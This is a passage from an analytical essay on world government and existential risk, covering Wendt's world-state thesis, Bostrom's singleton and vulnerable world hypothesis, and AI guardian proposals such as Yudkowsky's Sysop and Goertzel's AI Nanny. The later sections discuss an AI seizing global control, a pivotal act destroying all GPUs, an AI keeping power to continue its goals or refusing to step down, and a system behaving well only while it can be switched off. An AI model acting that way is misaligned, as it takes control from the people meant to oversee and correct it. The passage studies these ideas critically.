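Wendt guesses that a world state will emerge within "100–200(?) years", and says that his theory does not depend on the date. By "inevitable" he means that it will happen unless an outside shock, such as an asteroid impact, a plague or an ecological collapse, stops it. His list omits nuclear war, which would not be an outside shock, because on his own account anarchy keeps making war more destructive. He suggests that the memory of a regional nuclear war might push states together, but a larger war might leave no states to unite. His conclusion therefore has to be the much weaker claim that a world state will come if the weapons driving the process do not end it first.

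### Can people refuse?

Wendt made his name as a constructivist, a scholar who holds that ideas and social practices shape world politics and that actors can change them. His best-known slogan was that anarchy is what states make of it. In *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, Vaughn Shannon (2005) accused him of abandoning this view. Shannon argues that Wendt's theory neglects human agency while also relying on it, since people have to struggle for recognition but their choices cannot alter the outcome. For a constructivist, he says, a world state is possible but by no means inevitable, because history may move backward as well as forward. He adds that talk of inevitability draws attention away from the conditions that could make a world state possible.

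Wendt had anticipated some of this in 2003, arguing that struggles for recognition are intentional, that there are many routes to a world state, and that people remain responsible for what happens on the way. People who believe in the end state may also bring it about sooner, for better or worse, and he notes that Nazis and Bolsheviks committed terrible crimes in the name of such beliefs. In the Shannon and Wendt exchange, the case for thinking in terms of an end state is that it makes people aware of how their daily actions contribute to it, gives them hope of a world state, and supports the belief that collectives, like individuals, can decide their own fate.

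This preserves agency over how and when a world state forms, but Shannon was asking whether one must form at all. The appeal to collective choice seems to help Shannon's case more than Wendt's, because if humanity can decide its own fate, it can decide against a world state.

*Why a World State is Democratically Necessary* (Wendt, 2015) makes the theory depend even more on what people choose. Wendt still calls a world state inevitable, but now thinks the explanation needs a moral argument. Liberals hold that everyone has the same basic rights, and democrats hold that power should be accountable to the people it affects. Yet each sovereign state claims a final right to decide which foreigners are enemies and may be killed. Iraqis had no say in the American invasion of 2003 and no redress afterwards. A nation also can't simply declare itself a free association, because somebody must first decide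 who can vote on its membership, and deciding this by ethnicity or historical accident is not democratic. Wendt expects that Americans, confronted with this contradiction, will eventually choose their "better half".

The moral argument has force, but it makes the prediction more fragile because it assumes that liberal democracy has already spread across the world, and that people who notice a contradiction in their principles will resolve it by giving up sovereignty. They could instead keep sovereignty and live with the contradiction, or give up some of their liberalism. In 2003 Wendt had said that a world state would emerge whether or not anyone intended it.

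### Kant's objection

Immanuel Kant also thought that conflict gives history a direction. In *Of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace*, he argues that nature uses people's discord to bring about harmony among them, against their will. He expected this to end in a peaceful federation of independent republics. Hegel, working from the struggle for recognition, expected a world of separate nation-states in which war remained legitimate. Wendt starts from similar ideas but expects a world state. His main reasons for differing are modern weapons and his belief that states can acquire a shared identity as individuals do. Still, it is hard to be confident in any of these three theories when they are so similar but predict different outcomes.

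Kant opposed a world state on both practical and moral grounds. He thought laws weaken as a government's territory grows, so a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism", stifle the seeds of good and finally collapse into anarchy. He considered even a world of unfederated states, under the constant possibility of war, better than that. In *Perpetual Peace*, he argues that differences of language and religion keep peoples apart and give them pretexts for war, but that as culture grows they can agree on a peace that rests on a balance of vigorous, competing powers. He contrasts this with despotism, which makes peace by weakening everyone, on what he calls the graveyard of freedom. An earlier essay seems friendlier to a federation with powers of enforcement, so his view was less settled than the phrase "soulless despotism" suggests.

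Wendt answers that modern technology has removed the practical obstacle, and that a despotic world state would fail because its subjects would keep struggling for recognition. He adds that sovereign states are already despotic towards foreigners, who cannot hold them to account. In 2015 he pointed to India, a democracy of more than a billion people who speak hundreds of languages, as evidence that a very large state need not be tyrannical.

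In *What's Wrong With a World State*, his reply to Wendt in a debate at Hiram College, Timothy Burns (2015) denies that the evidence shows a world state to be inevitable, but he focuses on whether anyone should want one. He argues that Kant's deepest worry was the loss of self-rule, and that technology makes this worse because better communication gives a distant government more reach without turning strangers into a community. Some of his other reasons are weak. He regrets that a world without enemies would offer no more "finest hours" like Britain's in 1940, but that loss is small compared with the benefit of preventing nuclear war. The point about self-rule is better, and Wendt's claim that a despotism would eventually fall doesn't answer it, because some people would live and die under the despotism before it fell.

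### Balancing and mutual restraint

Realists, who see world politics as a contest for power and security, doubt that the contest ever ends. Kenneth Waltz argued that states disappear if they fail to balance against stronger rivals, so the survivors resist every bid for supremacy. In his account, this resistance keeps the world divided among multiple states, even if none of them intends that result.

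Wendt replies that sceptics must explain why the long consolidation of states would stop, perhaps with two states left to balance each other forever. He finds this implausible but gives little reason. Kavka's case is two nuclear powers deterring each other, and the Cold War lasted about four decades. Deterrence is unlikely to hold forever, but its failure would probably mean nuclear war, and a world state is only one possible outcome of that.

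Deudney wants states to bind one another through arms control and shared institutions, so that none can readily use its weapons and no superior power stands over them all. He calls this arrangement negarchy. He is sometimes counted among the advocates of world government because he thinks nuclear weapons have made separate states obsolete as providers of security. But he regards both anarchy and hierarchy as threats to security, since anarchy exposes people to attack from outside and hierarchy exposes them to their own rulers. His main example of negarchy is the United States before 1861, when the member states kept their own militias and the central government had only a small army. That union kept the peace among its members for decades, but it broke down in a civil war.

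In practice, Deudney's union might look very similar to Wendt's thinner world state, which keeps national armies and has no single ruler. Deudney and Wendt differ over what happens when a powerful member breaks the rules. Wendt thinks the system remains unstable until someone has the authority to compel that member to comply, while Deudney fears whoever holds such authority.

### From 600,000 political units to one

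Some evidence suggests a long trend towards larger political units. Wendt cites an estimate by the anthropologist Robert Carneiro that the world had 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC, compared with about 200 states today. Bostrom points to rising levels of organisation, from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation-states, and now regional alliances and international bodies. He extrapolates this trend to a singleton. He thinks his singleton hypothesis, that life originating on Earth will eventually form one, is more likely true than not.

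A falling count does not show that the count will reach one, or when. A straight line through Carneiro's two points would have left a single state about a year after Wendt's article appeared. It is more sensible to assume a constant rate of proportional decline. The fall from 600,000 to 200 is about eleven and a half halvings, or one every 260 years. Getting from 200 to one takes between seven and eight more, which puts a world state about 2,000 years away. Wendt's 2015 talk dates the 600,000 to 5,000 years ago, which raises the estimate to about 3,300 years. His own guess of a century or two must therefore rest on the theory, since the trend does not support anything so quick.

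The delay matters for existential security because, if existential risk stayed at one in six per century, humanity would have about a 69% chance of surviving two centuries but less than a 3% chance of surviving twenty.

Wendt acknowledges that much of the historical consolidation of states came through conquest, but he says conquest is no longer legitimate and expects the final stage to be gradual and voluntary. The record of large states absorbing small ones by force is therefore weak evidence of whether nuclear powers will merge by consent.

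The number of states has risen since 1945, mainly through decolonisation. Wendt thinks this supports his theory, because peoples whom empires had refused to recognise fought for and won recognition, and only recognised peoples can freely join something larger. This is a plausible account of why empires broke up. But the number of states cannot test the theory if mergers support it by consolidating authority and break-ups support it by satisfying the desire for recognition. Secession raises the same difficulty, since Wendt allows that more states may yet split. He thinks a world state could prevent secession by force, though force would provide only temporary security.

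The new states are less of a problem for Bostrom's version, because higher levels of organisation did appear: international organisations multiplied while empires dissolved. But most of these organisations let their members decide whether to go to war. The world can add many more layers of cooperation without a single agency at the top.

Recent events count against two of the signs of an emerging world state that Wendt offered in 2015. He thought the EU looked set for further consolidation, but British voters chose to leave it the following year. He also saw a growing habit of seeking UN authorisation for the use of force, but Russia invaded Ukraine without it in 2022. Neither event refutes his theory, because it allows for steps backward, and it is difficult to say what could refute it within the next few centuries.

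### What a decisive lead in AI would change

Bostrom gives other reasons for his prediction besides the trend. Demand for a singleton might grow as coordination problems become more pressing, or after a catastrophe, as the League of Nations and the United Nations were both founded after world wars. Better surveillance, reliable lie detection and AI could make a singleton easier to build, though cryptography could make a centralised one harder to build. Bostrom also describes a much faster route, in which one agency gains a decisive lead in AI or molecular nanotechnology and uses it to stop everyone else from catching up.

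Such a lead would undercut several older arguments. Deterrence fails if the leader can disable its rivals' nuclear forces, and the difficulty of getting suspicious states to agree does not matter if the leader does not need their agreement. Wendt's theory allows for conquest, but in 2015 he dismissed it, arguing that even the United States could not take over the world. A state with a superintelligence might not face the same limits.

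Wendt expects unequal empires to fall, but he bases this on a history in which rulers needed human soldiers, police and officials. If machines could do that work, an unequal world state might last indefinitely. AI therefore makes some kind of singleton more likely, but Wendt's consensual version less certain.

A realist would expect rivals to anticipate the lead and respond by racing, forming alliances or sabotaging the leader's laboratories. Their success would depend on how visible the lead was and how quickly the leader could use it. The American atomic monopoly lasted four years and produced no world state, partly because the United States had too few bombs to impose one. If an AI lead were equally short, or as hard to turn into control of other countries, the arguments about balancing and consent would still largely hold.

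## Two designs for a limited guardian: the Sysop Scenario and the AI Nanny

A state with a decisive lead in AI might use it to rule other countries. Some AI researchers have instead proposed a guardian AI, a superhuman system with a limited mandate to prevent catastrophe. The two best-known designs come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and entrepreneur. Yudkowsky's guardian, the Sysop, would have almost unlimited power but would mostly stay out of people's way. Goertzel's AI Nanny would be less intelligent and would have to give up control within 200 years, but it would interfere much more until then.

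### One operating system for all matter

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) is about how to build an AI that stays benevolent however intelligent it becomes. In a short interlude, Yudkowsky speculates that such an AI would probably become a Sysop (short for system operator), a superintelligence that serves as the operating system for all the matter in the solar system, and later for all of human space. He calls it "a living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself". Just as an operating system can block a program from writing to the disk, the Sysop would block anyone from using matter to attack someone else.

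People might hardly notice the Sysop. Someone who disliked interference could do anything he wanted with the matter he controlled, but if he tried to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house, he would get an "illegal operation" error. Yudkowsky admits that this sounds like a child's fantasy, but he uses it to argue that an all-powerful system doesn't have to meddle.

Yudkowsky's case for the Sysop starts from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most humans have become software and live in "polises", independent communities that each run on their own hardware. The polises are at peace, and he doesn't see why they would stay that way.

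Suppose every new superintelligence founds its own polis. Most are good, a few are evil but keep to themselves, and eventually one is an aggressor that consumes everyone not already protected by another superintelligence. Yudkowsky compares this to going through a deck of cards until the ace of spades turns up. If each new superintelligence has a 1% chance of being an aggressor, the chance of at least one aggressor is 63% among a hundred and over 99% among five hundred. A constant risk per century accumulates in the same way.

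Perfect defences would create a different problem, which Yudkowsky considers even worse. The rulers of a "hell polis" could create trillions of conscious minds and torture them, and nobody outside could break in to stop it. A Sysop would step in as soon as anyone tried to build such a place. It would also keep a presence on Earth, even if only people who had rejected advanced technology remained there, so that none of them could create an AI on a home computer and torment it.

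The two arguments are meant to work together, since weak defences leave people exposed to aggressors, while perfect ones would also protect torturers from anyone trying to stop them. But a polis might be able to hold out against any one neighbour and not against all of them at once. The others could then defeat an aggressor or rescue a torturer's victims without a single system in charge. *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) describes a similar net of AIs, whose combined intelligence is much greater than that of any rogue and which watch one another closely enough to stop one early. Nobody knows whether technology will lead to defences of this intermediate strength. The members would also have to let one another inspect them, which the Soviet Union refused to allow in 1946.

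Yudkowsky favours a Sysop only as protection against aggressors and hell polises, and would have no reason to favour one if someone showed that these would not arise or that a Sysop would not help against them. He lists several claims that would count in favour of separate civilisations, such as that it is unsafe to put all one's eggs in one basket, or that the frustration of people who hate Sysops would outweigh the frustration of people in hell polises. He calls all of these claims factual, but one of them is that it is morally unacceptable to impose any single moral rule on everyone, and no prediction about outcomes could settle that.

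Yudkowsky leaves the decision about whether to have a Sysop to the first superhuman benevolent AI, which he calls the Transition Guide, rather than to the programmers or a public vote. The AI would decide based on its moral principles and whatever facts it discovers. If it favoured a Sysop, he expects it would develop nanotechnology by the fastest route, turn itself into a Sysop or build one, and spread tiny machines across the Earth. It would then offer everyone a choice between staying and becoming software with an equal share of the solar system.

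### A nanny for two centuries

Ten years later, Goertzel (2011) agreed in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* that a superintelligence with reliably good values would be the best outcome, but thought that nobody had any idea how to build one. To him, Yudkowsky's proposals seemed to need astonishing breakthroughs, while dangerous technologies such as human-level AI, molecular assemblers and artificial organisms might need only a series of moderate advances and so arrive first. He wanted a less ambitious system to keep the world under control until people had worked out how to create a good Singularity (the transition to a world with minds far beyond the human level).

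His Nanny would be about as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would be connected to powerful surveillance systems, both online and in the physical world. It would control a huge number of robots and have links to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automation systems in people's homes. It would choose its actions by calculating which would best achieve an explicit set of goals. Goertzel lists seven:

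1. Avoid changing its built-in goals.
2. Avoid changing its own general intelligence rapidly.
3. Hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.
4. Help to abolish disease, involuntary death, and shortages of common goods such as food, water, housing and computers.
5. Stop anyone from developing a technology that could keep it from achieving its other goals.
6. Avoid actions whose results a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about them beforehand.
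7. Stay open to suggestions from thoughtful people that it may be misinterpreting its goals.

The first, second and sixth are strong inhibitions and the others are mandates. Goertzel offers the list as a rough sketch of a class of systems and calls the 200-year figure somewhat arbitrary.

He gives five premises for trying to build a Nanny:

1. Halting the advance of technology is impracticable.
2. Individuals and small groups can do more and more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
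3. Humans are becoming less able to monitor technology and prevent disasters.
4. A Nanny is significantly easier to build than a technology that would very probably launch a good Singularity.
5. Permanent or very long restrictions on new technology are undesirable.

The first three are close to the diagnosis Torres and Bostrom give. The fifth is a value judgement that explains why the Nanny is temporary. Most of the argument depends on the fourth, for which Goertzel offers little evidence beyond calling it common sense.

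He also answered a long list of objections. He thought a Nanny might be possible within a couple of decades, and that surveillance technology was advancing quickly anyway for more ordinary reasons. He accepted that installing one would take something like a world government. Either one party would impose it without asking anyone else, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate far more than they did then. He expected this to become easier as the dangers became more obvious.

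Some critics worried that the builders would secretly program the Nanny to obey only them. Goertzel replies that the builders would have a reason not to do this, because anyone who suspected it might capture and torture them for the password. This is a poor safeguard, because people who secretly commanded a superhuman system with an army of robots would be very hard to capture. His other suggestion, an open and democratic international project, is better, but it assumes much of the cooperation that the Nanny is supposed to make unnecessary.

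When Goertzel considers what would happen if someone discovered a fatal flaw just after the Nanny started running, his whole answer is "Oops." He agrees with those who find the idea odious, but replies that government is also odious and still necessary. He asks them for a less odious alternative that is at least moderately realistic.

### How limited are they?

| | Sysop | AI Nanny |
|---|---|---|
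| Scope | All matter in the solar system, later all of human space | The Earth, through surveillance, robots and automated systems |
| Duration | No end date | At most 200 years, though people might launch another |
| Intelligence | Superintelligence with no fixed ceiling | As far above humans as humans are above apes |
| Self-modification | Improves itself as fast as it safely can | Strong inhibition against rapid change |
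| Who decides to create it | The first benevolent AI | One powerful party, or governments acting together |

The Sysop and the AI Nanny differ less in intelligence than they seem to. Goertzel calls his Nanny "mildly superhuman", but when critics asked how it would spot someone building a machine smarter than itself, he told them to imagine a clever, friendly person supervising a room full of chimps. Yudkowsky uses a gap like the one between humans and chimpanzees as his example of strong transhuman intelligence. Goertzel's answer is reasonable, but it also means that humans would have about as much chance of checking the Nanny's work as the chimps have of checking their supervisor's.

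The Sysop stops people from harming or coercing one another, and otherwise does what they ask. Enforcing even this simple mandate could involve a lot of government. Taking more than one's share of the solar system's resources would break the rules, so the Sysop would have to keep track of who owns what. Yudkowsky also worries that people who can copy themselves might multiply until everyone is poor. He tentatively proposes requiring a minimum amount of matter, energy or computing power for each new person, a requirement the Sysop would presumably have to enforce. The rule against hell polises goes well beyond existential risk, since a community could torture its members forever without endangering anyone else. There are good reasons to want such a rule, but it requires the Sysop to know what is happening inside every computer.

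The Nanny has less power but an even broader mandate. Abolishing disease and scarcity would require it to manage a large part of the world economy. Goertzel may have included these goals because people would accept the Nanny more readily if it made their lives better, and because two centuries of avoidable deaths would be a terrible sacrifice for safety. But these goals have little to do with preventing catastrophe, which is not explicitly among the seven goals.

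The fifth comes nearest, and it protects the Nanny's ability to pursue its goals. A technology could threaten that ability without being able to kill anyone. Strong encryption would hide people from the Nanny's surveillance, and a rival AI might distribute food better and persuade people to switch. Security powers have often grown beyond their original purpose, but this one would be so broad from the start that a literal reading would let the Nanny ban both technologies.

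The sixth goal offers some protection against abuse, because the Nanny would avoid actions that a strong majority would oppose. However, it would not protect a minority that the majority is happy to see mistreated. It is also unclear what the Nanny should do if a strong majority wanted it to step down after thirty years. Refusing would go against most people's wishes, but stepping down would leave its other goals unfinished.

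At the handover, the Nanny has to cede control to a "more intelligent" AI, but nothing on the list requires that AI to be benevolent. Until then, the fifth goal gives the Nanny a reason to stop anyone from building a more intelligent AI, so researchers could study the problem for two centuries but might never be able to test their answers. Goertzel suggests that if they had not solved it by the end of that time, people could launch the Nanny again. They would need to regain control of the world first, and the third goal gives that control to another AI.

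A guardian that lasts 200 years also can't provide existential security by itself. At best it keeps people safe while they prepare for a more permanent arrangement.

### Is a safe Nanny any easier to build?

In 2012, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon disputed the premise that a Nanny would be easier to build than a self-improving AI. According to Turchin and colleagues, they objected that making a Nanny safe would require solving almost all the safety problems of a self-improving AI. Goertzel had already heard a more extreme claim, that a Nanny would be harder to build than a self-improving AI that keeps its friendly goals, and found it wholly implausible. He was probably right, but Muehlhauser and Salamon's objection is harder to answer.

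The Nanny does avoid some problems. It hardly rewrites its own code, so nobody has to prove that its goals would survive thousands of rewrites. It may also need a less complete understanding of what people value. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, describe Yudkowsky's warning that an AI with most human values, but not the value of novelty, might fill a solar system with minds that repeat one very satisfying experience forever. The Nanny would leave most of human life alone and then retire, so it would have less opportunity to make this kind of mistake.

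But most of what remains is difficult. To follow its goals, the Nanny has to know which deaths are involuntary and what billions of people would think of a plan if they understood it. It has to outwit people trying to evade it, without taking shortcuts that its designers would have forbidden if they had thought of them. It also has to accept correction while resisting changes to its goals. If the designers get a goal slightly wrong, the inhibition against changing goals protects the mistake, and the seventh goal helps only if the Nanny interprets that goal correctly. Goertzel concedes that it might not, and recommends getting a feel for a Nanny before giving it much power. This is sensible, but a system that behaves well while people can switch it off may behave differently once they can't.

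Both designers think that fear of a power-hungry AI comes from treating machines like people. Yudkowsky says that humans abuse power because evolution rewarded their ancestors for it, and he accepts that his plan depends on AI being different. Goertzel applies the same reasoning to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's argument that almost any AI would seek resources and power. He says that the argument applies mainly to AIs competing with rough equals, and the Nanny would have none. But as Sotala and Yampolskiy present the argument, it doesn't depend on competition. Extra resources and continued existence are useful for almost any goal, so an AI that didn't value power for its own sake could still have reasons to keep it. For example, a Nanny that was making progress against disease could make more if it stayed in power for another century.

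Current methods of building AI also strengthen the objection. Goertzel expected the first advanced systems to have explicit goals written by their designers. He admitted that turning an AI into a Nanny might be a more serious problem if its designers only weakly understood how it worked. He was thinking of copies of the human brain, but today's leading systems are neural networks, which learn their behaviour in training. Their developers understand only part of how they work and can't simply write the Nanny's seven goals into them.

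Some arithmetic shows how much depends on this. Suppose that trying to build a fully aligned superintelligence now would end in disaster with probability u. Trying to build a Nanny would end in disaster with probability q, and a superintelligence built after 200 years of research would do so with probability s. Going through the Nanny is safer only if

(1−q)(1−s) > 1−u.

If u is 50% and both q and s are 10%, the Nanny raises the chance of success from 50% to 81%. If the Nanny is nearly as hard to get right, with a q of 45%, then building it first helps only if s is below about 9%. If q equals u, building it first can't help, because the Nanny alone is as risky as going without it, and s can only add to that risk. These numbers are only illustrative, and the comparison leaves out the option of building neither.

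So the objection looks largely right about the Nanny that Goertzel described. Turchin and colleagues agree that a system that much more intelligent than humans would raise the same control problems as any other strong AI. They think a weaker one might be possible, if there is a level of intelligence high enough to control dangerous research but low enough for people to control the system. Nobody has shown that such a level exists.

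### Other ways to make all AI safe

The earlier survey by Sotala and Yampolskiy sorts proposals by where the safeguard lies: in society, in external constraints on an AI, or in the AI's internal design. They add that making only some AIs safe is not enough, because proposals also need a way to ensure that nearly all the others are safe or unable to do much harm. Turchin and colleagues base their own classification on this distinction. A local solution makes one AI safe, while a global solution ensures that no AI anywhere is dangerous. They divide the global ones into four groups:

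| Group | How it works | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | People ban advanced AI or prevent its creation | A treaty, limits on chip factories |
| One AI | The first superintelligent AI prevents the creation of others | The AI Nanny |
| Many AIs | A net of AIs polices its members | AIs that balance and monitor one another |
| Humans inside AI | Humans become part of the AI | Software copies of human minds |

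They group the Nanny with single AIs created through a collective effort, such as an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre. They don't discuss the Sysop, but it fits best with the single AIs that take power by themselves. Egan's polises would belong to the third group.

Turchin and colleagues also describe simpler versions of the Nanny. The least intelligent would be a surveillance system that enforces a ban on self-improving AI and does little else. Another would be a large international system that relies more on stored knowledge than on flexible reasoning, and a third a police force of many narrow AIs. They suggest building the knowledge-based version from opaque neural networks, which would make it hard for the system to improve itself, but also hard for anyone to check what it was going to do.

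These versions come closer to a minimal mandate than Goertzel's does, since they only have to stop people from building dangerous AI. They would do nothing directly about engineered pathogens or nuclear war.

Every design in the One AI group faces the problem of how the system would gain power. If an American system has to stop a Chinese one from being built, China could regard that as an act of war, and Turchin and colleagues warn that China might launch a nuclear strike before the American system was ready. Even announcing a plan to build such a system could draw in foreign and domestic secret services. Turchin and colleagues think a peaceful agreement to create a Nanny is unlikely under present conditions, unless an AI disaster frightens governments into giving up some of their sovereignty.

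### A single act in place of a guardian

Yudkowsky later moved away from the idea of a permanent guardian, at least as a first step. He and others at MIRI began writing about a "pivotal act", a single large action that would change humanity's long-term prospects, usually by preventing anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His usual example, which appears in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), is an AI that destroys all the world's GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. He says he isn't proposing this, only using it to give a rough idea of how powerful the AI would have to be.

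A pivotal act seems to be the smallest possible mandate, because the AI does one thing and stops. Its designers would have to specify only one task and its acceptable side effects, rather than everything that people value. But Yudkowsky argues that no weak act would be enough, and that any AI able to perform a sufficient one would be powerful enough to be very dangerous. Muehlhauser and Salamon found much the same difficulty in the Nanny.

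A single act also seems unlikely to be enough. If an AI destroyed every GPU, manufacturers could start making them again, and the AI would have to return every few years, which would make it a guardian. A single act would be enough only if people used the time it gave them to reach a safer position, which was also Goertzel's plan for the Nanny.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch criticised the plan in a 2022 essay on "pivotal act" intentions. He argued that a company that means to shut down every other AI project by force does harm long before it has the power to act. Outsiders have reason to distrust it, race against it or try to stop it, and its own staff may find it harder to trust one another. Critch agreed that the world might need some pivotal outcome, but wanted many institutions to bring it about together. His argument is close to the point about pre-emptive strikes, and the nuclear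 case supports it, since American talk of preventive war made Soviet cooperation less likely. Yudkowsky's side can answer that a process with many participants may be too slow if a single careless project could kill everyone. Critch's objection is still strong, because it applies even if the act itself would work perfectly.

Yudkowsky now wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence. In a 2023 essay for *Time* he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs, which states would enforce by bombing illegal data centres from the air if necessary. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and calls for an international ban. In the terms of Turchin and colleagues, he has moved from One AI to No AI, an option they reject as unethical,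 because it gives up the benefits of AI, and ineffective, because the pressure to build AI is so strong.

This position means that the Sysop's inventor no longer expects a superintelligence to get humanity safely through the period when people first learn how to build one, though it doesn't rule out a good Sysop some day. If he is right, ordinary states would have to do the enforcing during that period, and they would face all the difficulties they had in 1946.

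## Bostrom's vulnerable world and the proposal for universal surveillance

Yudkowsky's ban would have states stop one known dangerous technology. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what it would take to survive any dangerous technology, including ones nobody has thought of. He concludes that surviving some of these technologies would require states to watch everyone on Earth in real time. He does not say that states should do this, though many readers think he does.

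Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones do moderate harm or have mixed effects. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck because people have not been especially careful about what they invent. They also cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

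### Easy nukes

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A nuclear bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines a world in which a bomb needed only a battery, a piece of metal and some glass.

In that world Szilard would want to keep his idea secret, but he could not persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. Even if he convinced President Roosevelt and the government banned nuclear physics outside secret laboratories, students forced out of their departments would try to guess the reason, and some would succeed. Scientists abroad would find the answer independently. The government could try to confiscate glass and batteries, but they are everywhere, and the public would probably not accept losing them until several cities had been destroyed.

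In what Bostrom calls the optimistic version, people flee the cities, nobody uses electricity, and the police execute anyone they catch with banned materials. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can build a bomb. The danger then returns as soon as people relearn how to make glass and generate electricity.

The real world avoided this by luck, because nuclear weapons require materials that are hard to produce. The 1946 plan for international control depended on the same fact and would have been useless against a bomb made of household goods.

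### What the hypothesis claims

The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely", unless it "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". This condition is Bostrom's name for today's world order, and it has three features:

1. Limited preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people well enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
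2. Limited global governance. The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems when vital national security interests are at stake.
3. Diverse motives. Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves. He calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

Civilisation could survive even if the hypothesis is true. A vulnerability can end when protection becomes affordable, and better institutions can prevent it from causing a disaster while it lasts. Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that the hypothesis is false.

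The vulnerable world hypothesis is also very hard to test. Another safe century would not refute it, because the black ball could still be in the urn, and the only decisive confirmation would be the catastrophe. Anyone who acts on the hypothesis has to rely on a judgement about how likely it is to be true.

### Four kinds of vulnerability

Easy nukes are Bostrom's example of a Type-1 vulnerability: a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will very probably devastate civilisation with it. The more damage a single use does, the harder the technology can be to use and still pose this threat. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, one success would be enough to devastate civilisation, which Bostrom thinks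 would probably last only a few years.

In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors have a strong incentive to cause the destruction. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". During the Cold War, each side's missile submarines made a surprise attack pointless, because some would survive to retaliate. Had submarines been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whichever side struck first might have escaped almost unharmed. Mutual fear could then have started a war neither side wanted.

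Type-2b covers damage that accumulates from many small acts. Bostrom imagines a climate so sensitive to carbon dioxide that emissions which would actually cause about 3°C of warming cause 15°C or 20°C instead. No single driver or factory makes a noticeable difference, but each gains by continuing to emit. He guesses that saving less than 1% of their income might be enough to tempt half the world's people to do something that would devastate civilisation if that many did it.

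A Type-0 vulnerability is a hidden danger that destroys people who are acting in good faith. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute. In 1945 their colleagues had relied on another calculation, which showed that an atomic explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. If that calculation had been wrong, life on Earth would have ended that year. But the bomb's makers were racing Germany, so the disaster would have been partly a failure of coordination. Bostrom therefore prefers the example of "surprising strangelets", in which a physics experiment unexpectedly turns the planet into an exotic form of matter.

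### Why policing and governance

Bostrom considers four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world: restricting technology, changing people's motives, preventive policing and global governance. He thinks only policing and governance offer general protection.

Giving up technological progress would mean ending invention almost everywhere, and Bostrom regards permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe in its own right. Selective restraint is more sensible. Researchers could, for instance, avoid laser methods of enriching uranium and work on detecting disease outbreaks instead, so that protective technologies arrive before the dangers they address. This gives more time to prepare, but it does not help if attack always remains easier than defence.

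Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce Type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%. This follows from uncertainty about how many willing destroyers a future technology would require. It might take hundreds, each of whom destroys a city, or only one. Halving the residual shifts it by about 0.3 orders of magnitude, since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, and this prevents catastrophe only if the required number lies between the residual's old and new sizes. If every order of magnitude is equally likely, the chance of that is 10% when the possibilities span three orders of magnitude and 5% when they span six. Changing motives works better when only a few leaders could do the damage.

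Bostrom also considers narrower measures and finds gaps in all of them. Secrecy fails when other people can rediscover the idea, and controlling materials fails when they are already everywhere. Deterrence doesn't stop a person who doesn't care about being caught.

| Vulnerability | Restricting technology | Changing motives | Preventive policing | Global governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy nukes (Type 1) | Buys time | Little effect unless almost no destroyers remain | The main answer | Needed if some states refuse to police |
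| Safe first strike (Type 2a) | Buys time | Useful if a few leaders change | Might make it worse | The main answer |
| Worse global warming (Type 2b) | Buys time | Helps in a narrow range of cases | Rarely needed, as states can penalise polluters later | The main answer |
| Surprising strangelets (Type 0) | Works only if someone suspects the danger | No help, as nobody means harm | No help | Could at most enforce caution |

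Policing might make a first strike more likely because governments that control their people tightly have also been better at raising taxes, conscripting soldiers and spreading war propaganda. Policing also needs global governance. Bostrom argues that if one person with a pathogen could kill billions, it would be unacceptable for even a single state to leave its citizens unwatched. In his view, a country that refused because its constitution protects privacy would be like a failed state that shelters terrorists. This conclusion follows from his assumptions, but it is alarming because it gives other countries a reason to coerce a well-run democracy.

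Bostrom says that effective global governance would make the problem of a safe first strike "trivial", because the global authority would forbid such a strike. This is true almost by definition, but the authority has to exist first. The negotiators of 1946 could not create one, even though they agreed that atomic war had to be prevented.

### The high-tech panopticon

Bostrom sketches a "high-tech panopticon" to show what very intensive policing could look like. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag constantly uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies the wearer's activities, hand movements and nearby objects. When something looks suspicious, the software sends the feed to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" watches and listens.

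The officer can speak to the wearer and ask for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Someone who ignores repeated warnings may be arrested. People may remove the tag only in places with enough sensors of their own, including most buildings and vehicles. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them. Both people and AI monitor the officers. Encryption would not protect anyone, since the cameras would capture what people typed and read.

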